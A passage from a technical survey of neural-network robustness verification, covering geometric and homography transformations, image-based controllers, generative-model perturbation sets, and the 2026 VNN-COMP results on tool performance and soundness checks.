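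Certified accuracy depends more on the width of the pieces than on the quality of the fit. Narrowing the pieces from 6 degrees to 1 degree raises certified accuracy on MNIST from 86% to 98%, which is every image the network classifies correctly. Using more than ten samples per line brings almost no improvement, and neither does a finer grid once the pieces are small. DeepG could also have used narrow pieces, but each one took a lot of computation.

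The comparison with PWL also depends on the width of the pieces. With 6-degree pieces, PWL's extra lines help it certify 91% of the images, compared with 86% for Super-DeepG. With 1-degree pieces, Super-DeepG certifies 98% in 0.40 seconds. PWL's published time is 28.3 seconds, on different hardware. Cohen and colleagues could not run PWL, so they had no result for it with narrower pieces.

FGV can afford far narrower pieces still, but on a network without its special training they don't make up for the looser bounds. On the CIFAR-10 network, with rotations of up to 10 degrees and both methods on the same GPU, the results were:

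| Method | Piece width | Certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGV | 0.002° | 6% | 0.57 s |
| FGV | 0.0002° | 19% | 5.39 s |
| FGV | 0.00002° | 23% | 44.40 s |
| FGV | 0.000002° | 23% | 443 s |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 65% | 1.90 s |

The plateau at 23% is odd because interval bounds approach the network's true output as the pieces shrink, so in exact arithmetic FGV should eventually certify the remaining robust images. Rounding may contribute at these widths, but on MNIST FGV levels off at 70% with pieces more than 100 times wider. The level also depends on the network, since Yang and colleagues certified 38.8% with FGV on their own adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

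On networks trained for FGV, the two methods are much closer. Both certify about 94% on MNIST and about 63% on CIFAR-10. FGV takes 0.002 seconds on MNIST and Super-DeepG takes 0.17 seconds, while each takes roughly one second on CIFAR-10.

The largest test used TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The network came from the field's 2024 competition, had no geometric training, and classifies 59% of the test images correctly. For rotations of up to 5 degrees, Super-DeepG certified 18% in 3.73 seconds per image, using pieces 0.02 degrees wide. FGV reached 10% and then ran out of memory. For scaling and shearing of up to 2%, Super-DeepG led by only one percentage point (36% against 35% for scaling, and 48% against 47% for shearing), but it took about a third of the time. Tight lines therefore help most with rotation, at least on this network.

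### Homographies: when the camera moves

A moving camera can do more than rotate an image in its own plane. If the camera turns sideways, a square sign appears as a trapezium, which no combination of rotation, shearing, scaling and translation can produce from a square. The change between two views of a flat object is a homography, in which each new coordinate is a ratio of two affine functions of the old coordinates. The denominator accounts for distance from the camera.

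Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended PWL to these transformations. They derived a formula for where each pixel comes from, given the change in the camera's position and orientation. For a turn by an angle ψ around the vertical axis, with focal length f and a pixel at horizontal distance a from the image centre, the horizontal distance in the original image is

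f(f sin ψ + a cos ψ)/(f cos ψ − a sin ψ)

The Lipschitz step needs a finite slope, which the formula lacks where its denominator is zero. Durand and colleagues found that this happens only at rotations of 72 degrees or more, far outside the ranges they verify. Within those ranges, the source coordinates change fastest either at an end of the range or at one other angle given by a formula, so finding a valid L takes little computation.

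They also sped up the search by processing pixels in parallel and splitting the range from the start. For ordinary 5-degree rotations on CIFAR-10, computing the bounds took 99 seconds per image, down from 910, and for 20-degree rotations the bounds enclosed about 7% less area.

VENUS then checked competition networks on 100 images per dataset. When the camera rolled by up to 5 degrees, which rotates the image, 61% of cases on MNIST and 69% on CIFAR-10 were robust. For sideways turns of the same size, 25% and 7% were robust, and for upward or downward tilts, 5% and 10%. The traffic-sign networks had no certified cases for any camera movement, although 178 of those queries timed out. A classifier that tells pilots whether the runway is visible was certified on 16% of images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and on 1% for rotations of one degree.

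These low figures are partly due to the verifier, which checked each range in one piece and used pixel bounds that include images no camera position produces. On MNIST, the certified share fell from 76% for sideways turns of up to 1 degree to 25% for up to 5 degrees and zero for up to 10. Splitting the range might recover some of this loss. The proofs assume a flat scene in which nothing blocks the view, unless the camera only rotates, in which case the formula holds for any scene.

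### Controllers that steer from images

A robot that acts on camera images is harder to verify, because its actions determine what it sees next. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) uses DeepG's lines to enclose all the states such a system can reach. Different objects in the image move in different ways, so a single transformation of the whole image isn't enough. For example, in Acrobot, a standard simulated task with two linked arms, the first arm rotates about a fixed point and the second rotates about the end of the first.

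Their method handles one time step as follows:

1. Separate the scene into objects, each with its own image and a mask that marks which pixels it covers.
2. Express each object's movement as a function of the system's state, such as the angles of the two arms.
3. Use DeepG to bound every pixel of each object and each mask by affine functions of that movement.
4. Combine the objects into one image. A pixel that an object covers with weight α becomes α times the object's colour plus (1 − α) times whatever lies behind it. CROWN bounds these products.
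5. Pass the bounds through the controller network and then through the equations of motion to get a box that contains every possible next state.

The next time step starts from that box. The fourth step goes back to bounding products separately, but Estornell and colleagues found that this loosened the image bounds only slightly. They had to modify CROWN to start from DeepG's affine bounds, because the standard version would have turned them into fixed intervals and lost the connection to the state.

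On three simulated tasks, the method produced useful boxes for several time steps with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. At that size, bounding the image took 4 seconds per step for a single pendulum, 17 for a pole balanced on a cart and 26 for Acrobot. The boxes grow looser with every step, most visibly for Acrobot's second arm, because each step treats the whole previous box as reachable. The guarantee depends on knowing exactly how the state determines the image, which is possible with a simulator but not with a real camera.

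## Generative models placed before the network

Every transformation so far has had a formula that gives the altered pixels for a given angle, haze level or camera position. Nobody has such a formula for how snow, evening light or a worn road marking changes a photograph, but a trained network called a generative model, or generator, can take its place. The generator turns a short list of numbers, called latent variables, into an image. The verifier treats the generator and the classifier that follows it as one network and searches a ball or box of latent values.

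### Learning a set of changes from examples

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start from pairs of images, each an original x and an altered version of it. For changes in lighting, their pairs came from photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 kinds of light. From such pairs they train a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks:

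- The encoder sees both images and describes the change between them by a mean and a spread for each latent variable.
- The prior network sees only the original and predicts a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x) for the changes to expect.
- The generator takes the original and a latent vector z and produces an altered image g(z, x).

Training teaches the generator to reproduce the altered image and penalises differences between the encoder's output and the prior network's prediction. The finished model uses only the prior network and the generator. Wong and Kolter define the learned perturbation set of x as all images g(z, x) with z = μ(x) + σ(x)·u, where g is the generator, μ(x) and σ(x) are the prior network's outputs, and u lies in an L_2 ball of radius ε.

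A theorem guarantees that this set contains a close copy of the altered image for any pair on which the training objective is good enough, but it doesn't limit what else the set contains. Training controls the average error, which can stay small despite a tall, narrow spike. In one example, the error rises to a height a on an interval of width 2/a², so the average error shrinks as the spike grows. Random sampling would almost never hit the spike, but a sound verifier has to cover it and may return a counterexample there that resembles no real change.

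### Choosing the latent radius

The radius ε has no physical unit, so Wong and Kolter choose it from data. For each held-out pair, they measure the distance between the encoder's mean and the prior network's mean, in units of the predicted spread. If the prior network predicts a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.5, and the encoder returns 2.5, the distance is 3. They take the largest distance over all held-out pairs, because a set that is too small would understate what an attacker can do.

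For a model of 12 kinds of image corruption on CIFAR-10, this rule gave a radius of 28, although half of the encoded changes lie within 3.9 and three quarters within 10.2. Shrinking the ball removes whole kinds of corruption. At radius 5, the ball still contains defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but leaves out snow, frost and fog.

Wong and Kolter certified classifiers on this set with randomized smoothing, which repeatedly adds random noise to the latent vector and takes a vote among the resulting predictions. Its guarantee holds only with high probability. With the best of three noise levels, the method certified 39.4% of test images at radius 3.9. It certified no images at radius 10.2 with any of the three.

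### The problem with sigmoid outputs

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, wanted a deterministic proof over the same kind of set. They joined the generator to the classifier and let u vary within a radius δ. The original image x, μ(x) and σ(x) are fixed, which leaves eight free inputs.

The obstacle in 2022 was the generator's last layer. Image generators usually end in sigmoid or tanh functions, which keep pixel values in range. The joined network therefore had 784 sigmoids in the middle for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Most exact verifiers accepted only piecewise-linear networks. CROWN and DeepPoly could bound sigmoids but could not tighten bounds that were too loose. α,β-CROWN solved 29 of 35 sigmoid problems from the 2021 competition and stopped on the others before the time limit, apparently because it had no other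 methods to apply.

Wu and colleagues adapted a standard technique from software verification, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement:

1. Enclose every sigmoid between two lines, as CROWN does.
2. Ask Marabou whether the property can fail in this piecewise-linear problem. If it can't, the property holds.
3. If Marabou returns a candidate counterexample, compare each sigmoid's output in the candidate with its true value. If they all match, the counterexample is real.
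4. Otherwise, add tighter bounds for some of the sigmoids that don't match, and return to step 2.

Suppose a sigmoid's input ranges from 0 to 4. The lower bound, a straight line between the ends of the curve, passes through 0.62 at input 1, where the true value is 0.73, so a candidate counterexample that uses the point (1, 0.62) is spurious. The refinement adds a lower bound made of two segments that meet at (1, 0.73), with slopes 0.23 and 0.08. This rules out the candidate, and Marabou can split the new bound into two cases as it does a ReLU.

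The method adds at most 30 such bounds in the first round and doubles the limit each round after that. Giving every sigmoid finer bounds from the start worked less well because Marabou had to check many more cases.

The table gives the average largest δ that each method certified on 100 images, for four of the ten pairs of generator and classifier.

| Generated change | Two lines per sigmoid, no search | Two lines, with Marabou's search | With refinement |
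|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST shear, smallest networks | 0.104 | 0.139 | 0.157 |
| MNIST shear, largest networks | 0.082 | 0.116 | 0.122 |
| CIFAR-10 fog, first pair | 0.219 | 0.273 | 0.287 |
| CIFAR-10 fog, last pair | 0.120 | 0.154 | 0.172 |

In all ten pairs, refinement raised the certified δ by 5% to 13% compared with the search alone, but it usually took several times as long. The obstacle has now mostly been removed, since GenBaB lets α,β-CROWN branch on sigmoids directly.

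### How much a latent radius covers

With refinement in place, Wu and colleagues counted how many of 100 correctly classified images they could certify within 20 minutes each:

| Generated change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

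Each row uses its own generator, which scales δ by its own predicted spread, so the same δ can mean a large rotation but a slight change of brightness. The rows therefore don't establish that the MNIST classifier is more robust to brightness changes than to rotation.

These radii are also small. The model treats u as eight independent standard normal values, and fewer than one draw in 2,000 has all eight between −0.5 and 0.5. The proofs may cover a much larger share of altered images, because a shear has only one underlying parameter and some latent variables may hardly affect the picture. If only one latent variable mattered, they would cover 38% of altered images. Either way, the proofs concern changes close to the average change the prior network predicts.

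Despite the paper's title, its training images came from code that shears ordinary images, blurs them or adds fog. Rotation and brightness changes have exact formulas, so the layers and pixel bounds described earlier would give a guarantee about the transformation itself. The experiments show that the verification works, but they don't measure how well a generator learns real weather.

Comparing training methods is more informative, because all the classifiers were evaluated on the same generated shears. Two networks had nearly the same accuracy on generated images, 78.7% and 79.5%, but at δ = 0.1 Wu and colleagues certified 37.0% of images for the first and 73.8% for the second. For a network trained with knowledge of the expected change, they certified 86.6%.

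### An aircraft that steers by generated images

Katz, Corso and colleagues had encountered the same problem a year earlier in a control system, described in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). (The first author is Sydney Katz, not Guy Katz of Reluplex.) A camera on an aircraft's wing photographs the runway, and software shrinks the picture to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a simple formula turns these into a steering angle.

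A verifier can't check all 128-pixel images, and nobody can write down which of them look like a runway. Katz, Corso and colleagues therefore trained a generator with four inputs. Two are the aircraft's position and heading, and the other two are latent variables for everything else that changes the view, such as whether a centreline dash is visible.

The generator was first trained as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The verifier required a plain ReLU network, so one with four hidden layers of 256 neurons was trained to imitate the first generator. This avoided the sigmoid problem without changing the verifier.

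The proof covers the whole drive along the runway:

1. Divide the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, with the latent variables anywhere in their box, find the smallest and largest steering angle. DeepZ supplies the bounds, and splitting the four inputs tightens them to within 0.0001.
3. Use the equations of motion to list every cell the aircraft could reach in the next time step.
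4. Follow these links from cell to cell.

If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the controller keeps it on the runway, brings it close to the centre within 16 seconds, and holds it there.

The first verification runs showed that the generator often produced flawed images near the edges of the latent box. Katz, Corso and colleagues therefore cut each latent range from ±1 to ±0.8, which removes 36% of the box. They found that this hardly affected how well the generator covered the training images. The correction was sensible, but it makes the set of images to which the final theorem applies depend partly on the researchers' judgement of what looks realistic.

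Step 3 also loses precision because it discards the link between each state in a cell and the steering angle it led to. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) adds the equations of motion to the network as another layer. It also chains several time steps into one larger network, with new latent variables at each step, and bounds that network with α,β-CROWN or the exact verifier nnenum. The older method's final set of reachable states is 175% larger.

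### From research problems to competition benchmarks

Both the classifier and the controller problems became part of the annual competition. The Marabou team proposed dist_shift, which *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) describes as a generator joined to an MNIST classifier. The generated change is a shear, and the latent ball is centred on the mean that a prior network computes for the image. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) gives the same description, and Ladner and colleagues still list the benchmark in 2026.

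LinearizeNN uses the taxiing system. The verifier must show that the joined network stays within a given error of a linear function over a small region of states and latent values. If it does, an engineer can analyse the aircraft's motion with the linear function and an error term instead of the network.

| System | Inputs that vary | Values in the image | Generator | Network behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
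| MNIST shear, largest networks of Wu and colleagues | 8 latent | 784 | 400 ReLUs, 784 sigmoids | classifier with hidden layers of 128 and 64 |
| CIFAR-10 fog | 8 latent | 3,072 | 4,096 ReLUs, 3,072 sigmoids | small convolutional classifier |
| Aircraft taxiing | 2 state, 2 latent | 128 | 4 layers of 256 ReLUs | network that estimates position and heading |

The MNIST network has 792 inputs, but the specification fixes 784 of them to the original image, leaving eight latent variables free. Dividing each free range into ten parts gives 10,000 boxes for the taxiing system and 100 million for the MNIST network, so even eight latent variables are too many for a simple grid.

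The competition's cGAN benchmark also places a generator before a second network, but that network is the discriminator trained with it, not a classifier or controller under test. The generator produces an image of a car ahead at a requested distance, and the discriminator estimates the distance from the image. The property is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. A proof shows that the two networks agree, which they could do even if the generator placed the car too far away and the discriminator underestimated the distance by the same amount.

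### What the generator leaves out

A proof over a latent set covers only the images the generator produces from that set. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with a generator "does not guarantee safety in the real world", but argue that the analysis still goes beyond simulation and testing.

If the generator produces unrealistic images, proofs remain valid but some counterexamples could never occur, as with the unclipped brightness layer. If it fails to produce some realistic images, the proof doesn't cover them, and the verifier's output doesn't reveal the gap. Such a generator can make a classifier look more robust than it is. In the extreme case, a generator that ignored its latent variables and always returned the original image would let a verifier certify every correctly classified image at every radius.

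Wu and colleagues reply that failures are useful whichever network causes them. A person can look at the counterexample and decide whether the classifier misclassified a reasonable image or the generator produced a bad one, perhaps because it had too little training data of that kind. This is a good answer to the problem of bad generated images, but it doesn't help with images the generator can't produce, because those never appear as counterexamples. They also argue, correctly, that a successful proof establishes robustness on a large class of inputs, but the proof doesn't show how much of the real variation that class contains, which is an empirical question.

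Katz, Corso and colleagues measured how well their generators covered the training images. For each training image, they used a verifier to find the closest image the generator can produce for the same state. The generator's recall is the share of training images for which this distance falls within a chosen limit. Recall was low for a small generator trained directly as a GAN, which produced only views of the runway between two dashes. The generator used in the proofs came much closer to the training images. But all the training images came from a flight simulator and showed a single 200-metre stretch of one runway, so good recall is little evidence that the generator covers other runways or weather.

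A small pixel ball around every generated image would not currently close the gap, because the errors are too big for the ball to reach the real images. On the CIFAR-10 corruptions, the closest image Wong and Kolter found in the learned set had an average squared error of 0.005 per pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is an L_2 distance of about 3.9, roughly 30 times the largest CIFAR-10 radius in the SDP-CROWN experiments.

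A better generator would help, and it need not be larger. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, give the latent variables a physical meaning, such as lighting, and record their true values with each simulated training image. A box of latent values then describes a known range of conditions. They compared their models with the earlier GANs on images held out from training, using structural similarity, a score that equals 1 for identical images:

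| System | GAN parameters | GAN similarity | New model's parameters | New model's similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 232,000 | 0.849 | 231,000 | 0.904 |
| Emergency braking, grey images | 430,000 | 0.449 | 30,000 | 0.713 |
| Emergency braking, colour images | 3.86 million | 0.489 | 29,000 | 0.823 |

The new models have an advantage in this test because, unlike GANs, they were trained to maximise structural similarity. Still, the GANs' low scores on the braking images suggest that proofs based on them have little relevance to the images a camera would capture.

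In the braking task, a car must stop before it reaches an obstacle, and Akinwande and colleagues divide the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With the grey-image GAN, the method of Cai and colleagues had left 3,868 cells undecided. Akinwande and colleagues decided all 10,000 in 1,043 GPU-hours, proving 6,536 safe and finding failures in 3,464. With their own colour model, they have proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498 after 550 GPU-hours. Nearly all of the remaining 1,825 cells have not yet been analysed.

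For the colour images, they also replaced the original distance-estimating network, an attention-based model with 1.73 million parameters, with a small convolutional one. In ten GPU-hours, their procedure proved 120 cells safe with the replacement and 10 with the original. The replacement was less accurate, with an average error of 0.38 metres compared with 0.17 for the original.

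## The 2026 competition: how current tools perform and whether their answers can be trusted

Most of the results so far come from papers whose authors chose the networks, the time limits and the rival tools. The annual competition, VNN-COMP, removes much of that freedom. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools from 11 teams on 3,373 problems in the main track and 245 in an extended track.

### Formats, machines and points

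Every network comes in the standard ONNX format and every property in the standard VNN-LIB format, so all tools receive the same problem. Each team picks one of three cloud machines that cost the same to rent. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and the other two have fewer processors and a GPU. Ten of the 13 tools ran on the machine with the larger GPU, which has 24 GB of memory.

A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if it guesses right more than 15 times in 16. The organisers then rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. They count a negative benchmark total as 0, which limits how much wrong answers on one benchmark can lower a tool's overall score. Speed does not affect the score as long as the tool answers within the time limit.

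| Tool | Place | Score, of 2,400 | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised bounds with branch and bound, had the best or joint best score on 21 of the 24 main benchmarks. Its developers also proposed seven of them. It had won in 2025 as well, when Kaulen and colleagues used the same points and NeuralSAT came second. NeuralSAT's wrong answers cost it third place in 2026. Had it answered "unknown" in those 94 cases, its score would have been about 1,866.

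### A verifier written with a coding agent

The runner-up, vibecheck, was a new tool that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University wrote in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines known methods, including zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and α-CROWN's adjustable slopes, with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that its developers call "maybe new". It solved only 56 fewer problems than α,β-CROWN in the main track. Their group's older verifier, nnenum, runs without a GPU and finished 11th, with 58 wrong answers.

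This is strong evidence that a small team can now rebuild the field's main techniques quickly. It is harder to tell whether anyone should rely on the proofs from vibecheck, or from any other tool in the table, because the competition deducts points for a false proof only if somebody has a counterexample to it.

### What the baseline solved

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote SuperSimple to find out how much of the competition still needs advanced methods. It first searches for a counterexample with projected gradient descent, then tries CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if none of these works. It never splits a problem, and it ran without a GPU.

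SuperSimple solved 1,551 problems, or 46%. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the more elaborate methods help mainly with proofs. It solved 149 of 150 problems on a benchmark of malware classifiers, which suggests that this benchmark can no longer be used to tell good verifiers from simple ones.

### Ordinary pixel balls

Four benchmarks involve L_infinity balls around photographs. The cifar100 and tinyimagenet benchmarks use residual networks with up to 3.8 million parameters, and vit uses small vision transformers, which have attention layers. The last benchmark uses networks trained to be easy to certify. For 36 of its 60 problems, α,β-CROWN had either taken more than 100 seconds or failed to find an answer within 1,000 seconds. Each table cell gives the number of proofs, then the number of counterexamples.

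| Benchmark | Problems | α,β-CROWN | vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cifar100 | 200 | 127, 33 | 125, 33 | 88, 31 | 104, 33 | 0, 33 |
| tinyimagenet | 200 | 139, 38 | 139, 39 | 75, 35 | 100, 36 | 0, 35 |
| vit | 200 | 123, 0 | 111, 0 | 70, 0 | 63, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Certified training | 60 | 27, 11 | 22, 11 | 6, 10 | 16, 4 | 0, 11 |

SuperSimple's column is all zeros partly because the first three benchmarks exclude, by design, images that plain CROWN could already verify. This also makes the percentages a poor measure of how often a verifier succeeds on a randomly chosen image. They are still useful for comparing tools, and the two leaders are well ahead of the rest.

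On the vit benchmark, ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales that came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Nobody has refuted any of them. But the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all images for which an attack succeeds, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Until an independent check confirms the extra 77 proofs, they are weak evidence that ACT handles transformers better than α,β-CROWN.

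### Networks with a generator inside

The three benchmarks that place a generator before a second network look much easier:

| Benchmark | Problems | Free inputs | α,β-CROWN | vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cgan2026 | 21 | 5 | 8, 12 | 8, 12 | 8, 11 | 4, 12 | 0, 0 |
| dist_shift | 72 | 8 | 64, 8 | 64, 8 | 64, 8 | 64, 8 | 53, 8 |
| linearizenn | 60 | 4 | 59, 1 | 59, 1 | 59, 1 | 59, 1 | 14, 1 |

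On dist_shift, bounds without splitting prove 53 of the 64 robust cases, even though the network has 784 sigmoids in the middle. On linearizenn, most of the proofs need splitting, which takes little computation because there are only four inputs. The cgan2026 networks are the largest of the three, with up to 68 million parameters and in some cases a transformer, yet the two leading tools left only one problem unsolved.

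The table shows that current verifiers can run on networks that involve generated images, and that several can finish. It does not show that generated images are easier to verify than pixel noise. The designers chose small ranges for the latent variables, and developers have had time to tune their tools for these benchmarks, since dist_shift has been in the competition since 2023 and linearizenn since 2024. Outside the competition, α,β-CROWN gave no answer on most queries for Refaeli and colleagues' learned blur model, even though the model had only four parameters.

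### Camera motion as a pixel box

The metaroom benchmark belongs in a different group because the verifier receives a pixel box with 5,376 independent inputs, even though only one quantity really varies. Its images show indoor objects seen by a camera that moves forward or turns slightly, but the network contains no layer that turns this motion into an image. Instead, the designers projected a dense 3D scan of the room into images beforehand and gave each pixel its own lower and upper limit over the range of motion.

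Metaroom measures how well a tool handles a small pixel box. α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and a newer tool, Bright, each solved 99 of the 100 problems. The camera movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, which keeps the box small enough for the tools to handle. A proof covers the camera motion only if the box contains every image the moving camera would see, and the verifier cannot check that.

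### Answers that nobody can contradict

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but most proofs have no comparably easy check. The organisers put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation, and they accept "proved" unless a valid counterexample turns up.

SobolBox, for example, samples and optimises the network's outputs and may answer "proved" if it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that these answers are unsound. It still got full marks on linearizenn, with the same 59 "proofs" as α,β-CROWN. On cgan2026 it received credit for nine "proofs", one more than any actual verifier, but two other answers were wrong and its score there fell to zero. NNV and its successor n2v can also return guarantees that hold only with some probability, and the scoring has no separate category for those.

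The published count of wrong answers combines two kinds of error: false proofs, and missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate had by far the most errors, 955, at least partly because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT made 86 of its 94 errors on a benchmark of sentence classifiers, but the totals are not enough to tell which kind they were. Sometimes the totals do narrow it down. On the aircraft collision networks, where 47 properties are false, ACT found valid counterexamples for 46 and gave three wrong answers. At most one of the three could be a false proof, so at least two were missing or invalid counterexamples.

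### How rounding breaks a valid proof

Most verification methods model networks in exact real arithmetic, but computers run them in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. Single precision, the usual choice, keeps about seven significant digits. For example, between 16,777,216 and 33,554,432 it can store only even integers.

Take a network with one input x between 0.4 and 1 and

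margin = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 − 0.2

Over the real numbers, the margin is x − 0.2, which is at least 0.2, so the property holds and a verifier can prove it. In single precision, x + 16,777,216 rounds to 16,777,216 for every allowed x, so the computed margin is −0.2 and the property fails on every input. If a program adds the two constants first, they cancel to 0, so the result also depends on the order of operations. Useful networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but they add thousands of rounded terms, which can change the sign of a margin close to zero.

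Rounding errors in the verifier's own arithmetic are a separate risk. If the exact lower bound is −0.000001 and rounding pushes it up to +0.000001, the verifier reports a property as proved when its exact bound doesn't prove it, even over the real numbers. DeepZ guards against this by rounding outward. PyRAT's developers also claim floating-point soundness, but in 2026 they limit the claim to runs on a CPU, and they entered the competition on a machine with a GPU. α,β-CROWN can run in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, and using 64-bit makes rounding errors much smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

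### Counterexamples without tolerance

Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that slightly violated the specification. With this tolerance, one tool can correctly prove a property while another has a counterexample to it accepted. For example, the small network from the CROWN section has a true minimum margin of 2.5 − 2ε on an L_infinity ball of radius ε. At radius 1.2499 the minimum is 0.0002, so the property holds. But if the organisers allow inputs to exceed the radius by 0.0002, a tool can submit x1 = 1.2501, where the margin is −0.0002.

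In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the input to satisfy the specification exactly. They run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software, on a CPU, and check the outputs:

- If the outputs also violate the property exactly, the counterexample counts, and any tool that claimed a proof loses 150 points.
- If the outputs miss by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its 10 points, but its counterexample cannot be used against anyone else's proof.

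This is a sensible compromise because a tool doesn't lose points over a rounding difference in the output, but it also can't win points by using an input outside the ball. The organisers admit that their reference run also involves rounding, so some borderline cases could have a different result on other software.

### Hidden counterexamples

Better checking of counterexamples cannot catch a false proof when no tool finds a counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench to address this case. Some of its problems contain deliberately built counterexamples that are hard for standard attacks to find. A verifier that claims a proof for one of these problems must be wrong, even if no competitor finds the counterexample.

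The 2026 version has 60 problems on two networks, one plain and one residual. Both networks use only common operations so that most tools can run on them.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

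Hiding the counterexamples works, at least against simple attacks. SuperSimple's gradient search found none of them, although on cifar100 it had found as many counterexamples as the two leaders. No tool received credit for more than 14 proofs, which is consistent with a set of 14 robust cases and 46 with a planted counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer of the competition on this benchmark, which came from its own team, and lost first place on it as a result. It is unclear whether the wrong answer was a false proof or a failed counterexample.

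A second benchmark, sat_relu, also has known answers. It encodes 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas as networks, with the kind of translation Katz and colleagues used to study how hard verification is. α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright got all 100 right. All 14 of SuperSimple's errors were on this benchmark. A counterexample must set every variable to exactly 0 or 1, so an approximate search that only gets close to those values does not find one.

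These tests can expose an unsound verifier, but passing them does not show that a verifier is sound. For example, neither would catch a bug in the bounds for sine functions, because all the networks they use are ReLU networks.

### Checking the computation itself

A stronger safeguard is for the verifier to output a certificate that a separate, simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal for the competition. PANDA, the zero-knowledge system that Zhong and colleagues built for CROWN, is an example of how this can work, though its main purpose is to keep the network's weights secret.

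1. The company that owns the network runs CROWN in integer arithmetic and records every intermediate value.
2. It publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights and to this record. The commitment reveals nothing, but the company can't change the values afterwards.
3. It proves that each step follows from the one before: the matrix products, the separation of positive and negative coefficients, the lines around each activation and the final comparison.
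4. Anyone can check these proofs without seeing the weights.

CROWN searches for the lines that bound each activation function, and repeating that search inside a cryptographic proof would be slow. The proof instead checks only that each line is valid. As in SLiR, this means comparing the line with the curve only at the ends of the activation's input range and at the points where the curve has the same slope as the line. An S-shaped function such as tanh has a given positive slope at no more than two points, so four comparisons are enough.

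The upper line 0.5x + 0.27 from the earlier tanh example comes closest to the curve at x = 0.88, where the line is at 0.710 and the curve at 0.707. Zhong and colleagues also rewrote the conditions so that they don't reveal to the checker whether the two points of equal slope fall inside the range, because that would leak information about the weights.

Checking a proof this way does not save computation. For a four-layer ReLU network with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer, CROWN takes 0.44 seconds, producing the proof takes 226 seconds, and checking it takes 9.6 seconds. Someone who has the weights would do better to run CROWN again. The timings come from simplified versions of the protocols that don't yet hide everything. Zhong and colleagues expect the full versions to slow the prover by a small constant factor.

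Rounding is a problem here too. The proof shows that the integer computation satisfies the required equations and inequalities, but Zhong and colleagues have not proved that this implies robustness of the original floating-point network, or even of the version with rounded weights. In their tests, PANDA certified every case that CROWN certified, and on the larger networks the output bounds differed by at most 6.33%. These results are reassuring, but they don't give an auditor a guarantee. Zhong and colleagues point to Azkaban, a system developed concurrently and based on DeepZ, which accounts for the rounding rigorously but takes longer to produce its proofs. PANDA also covers only a single run of CROWN, whereas a proof by branch and bound may contain thousands of cases.

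### Guarantees that hold with some probability

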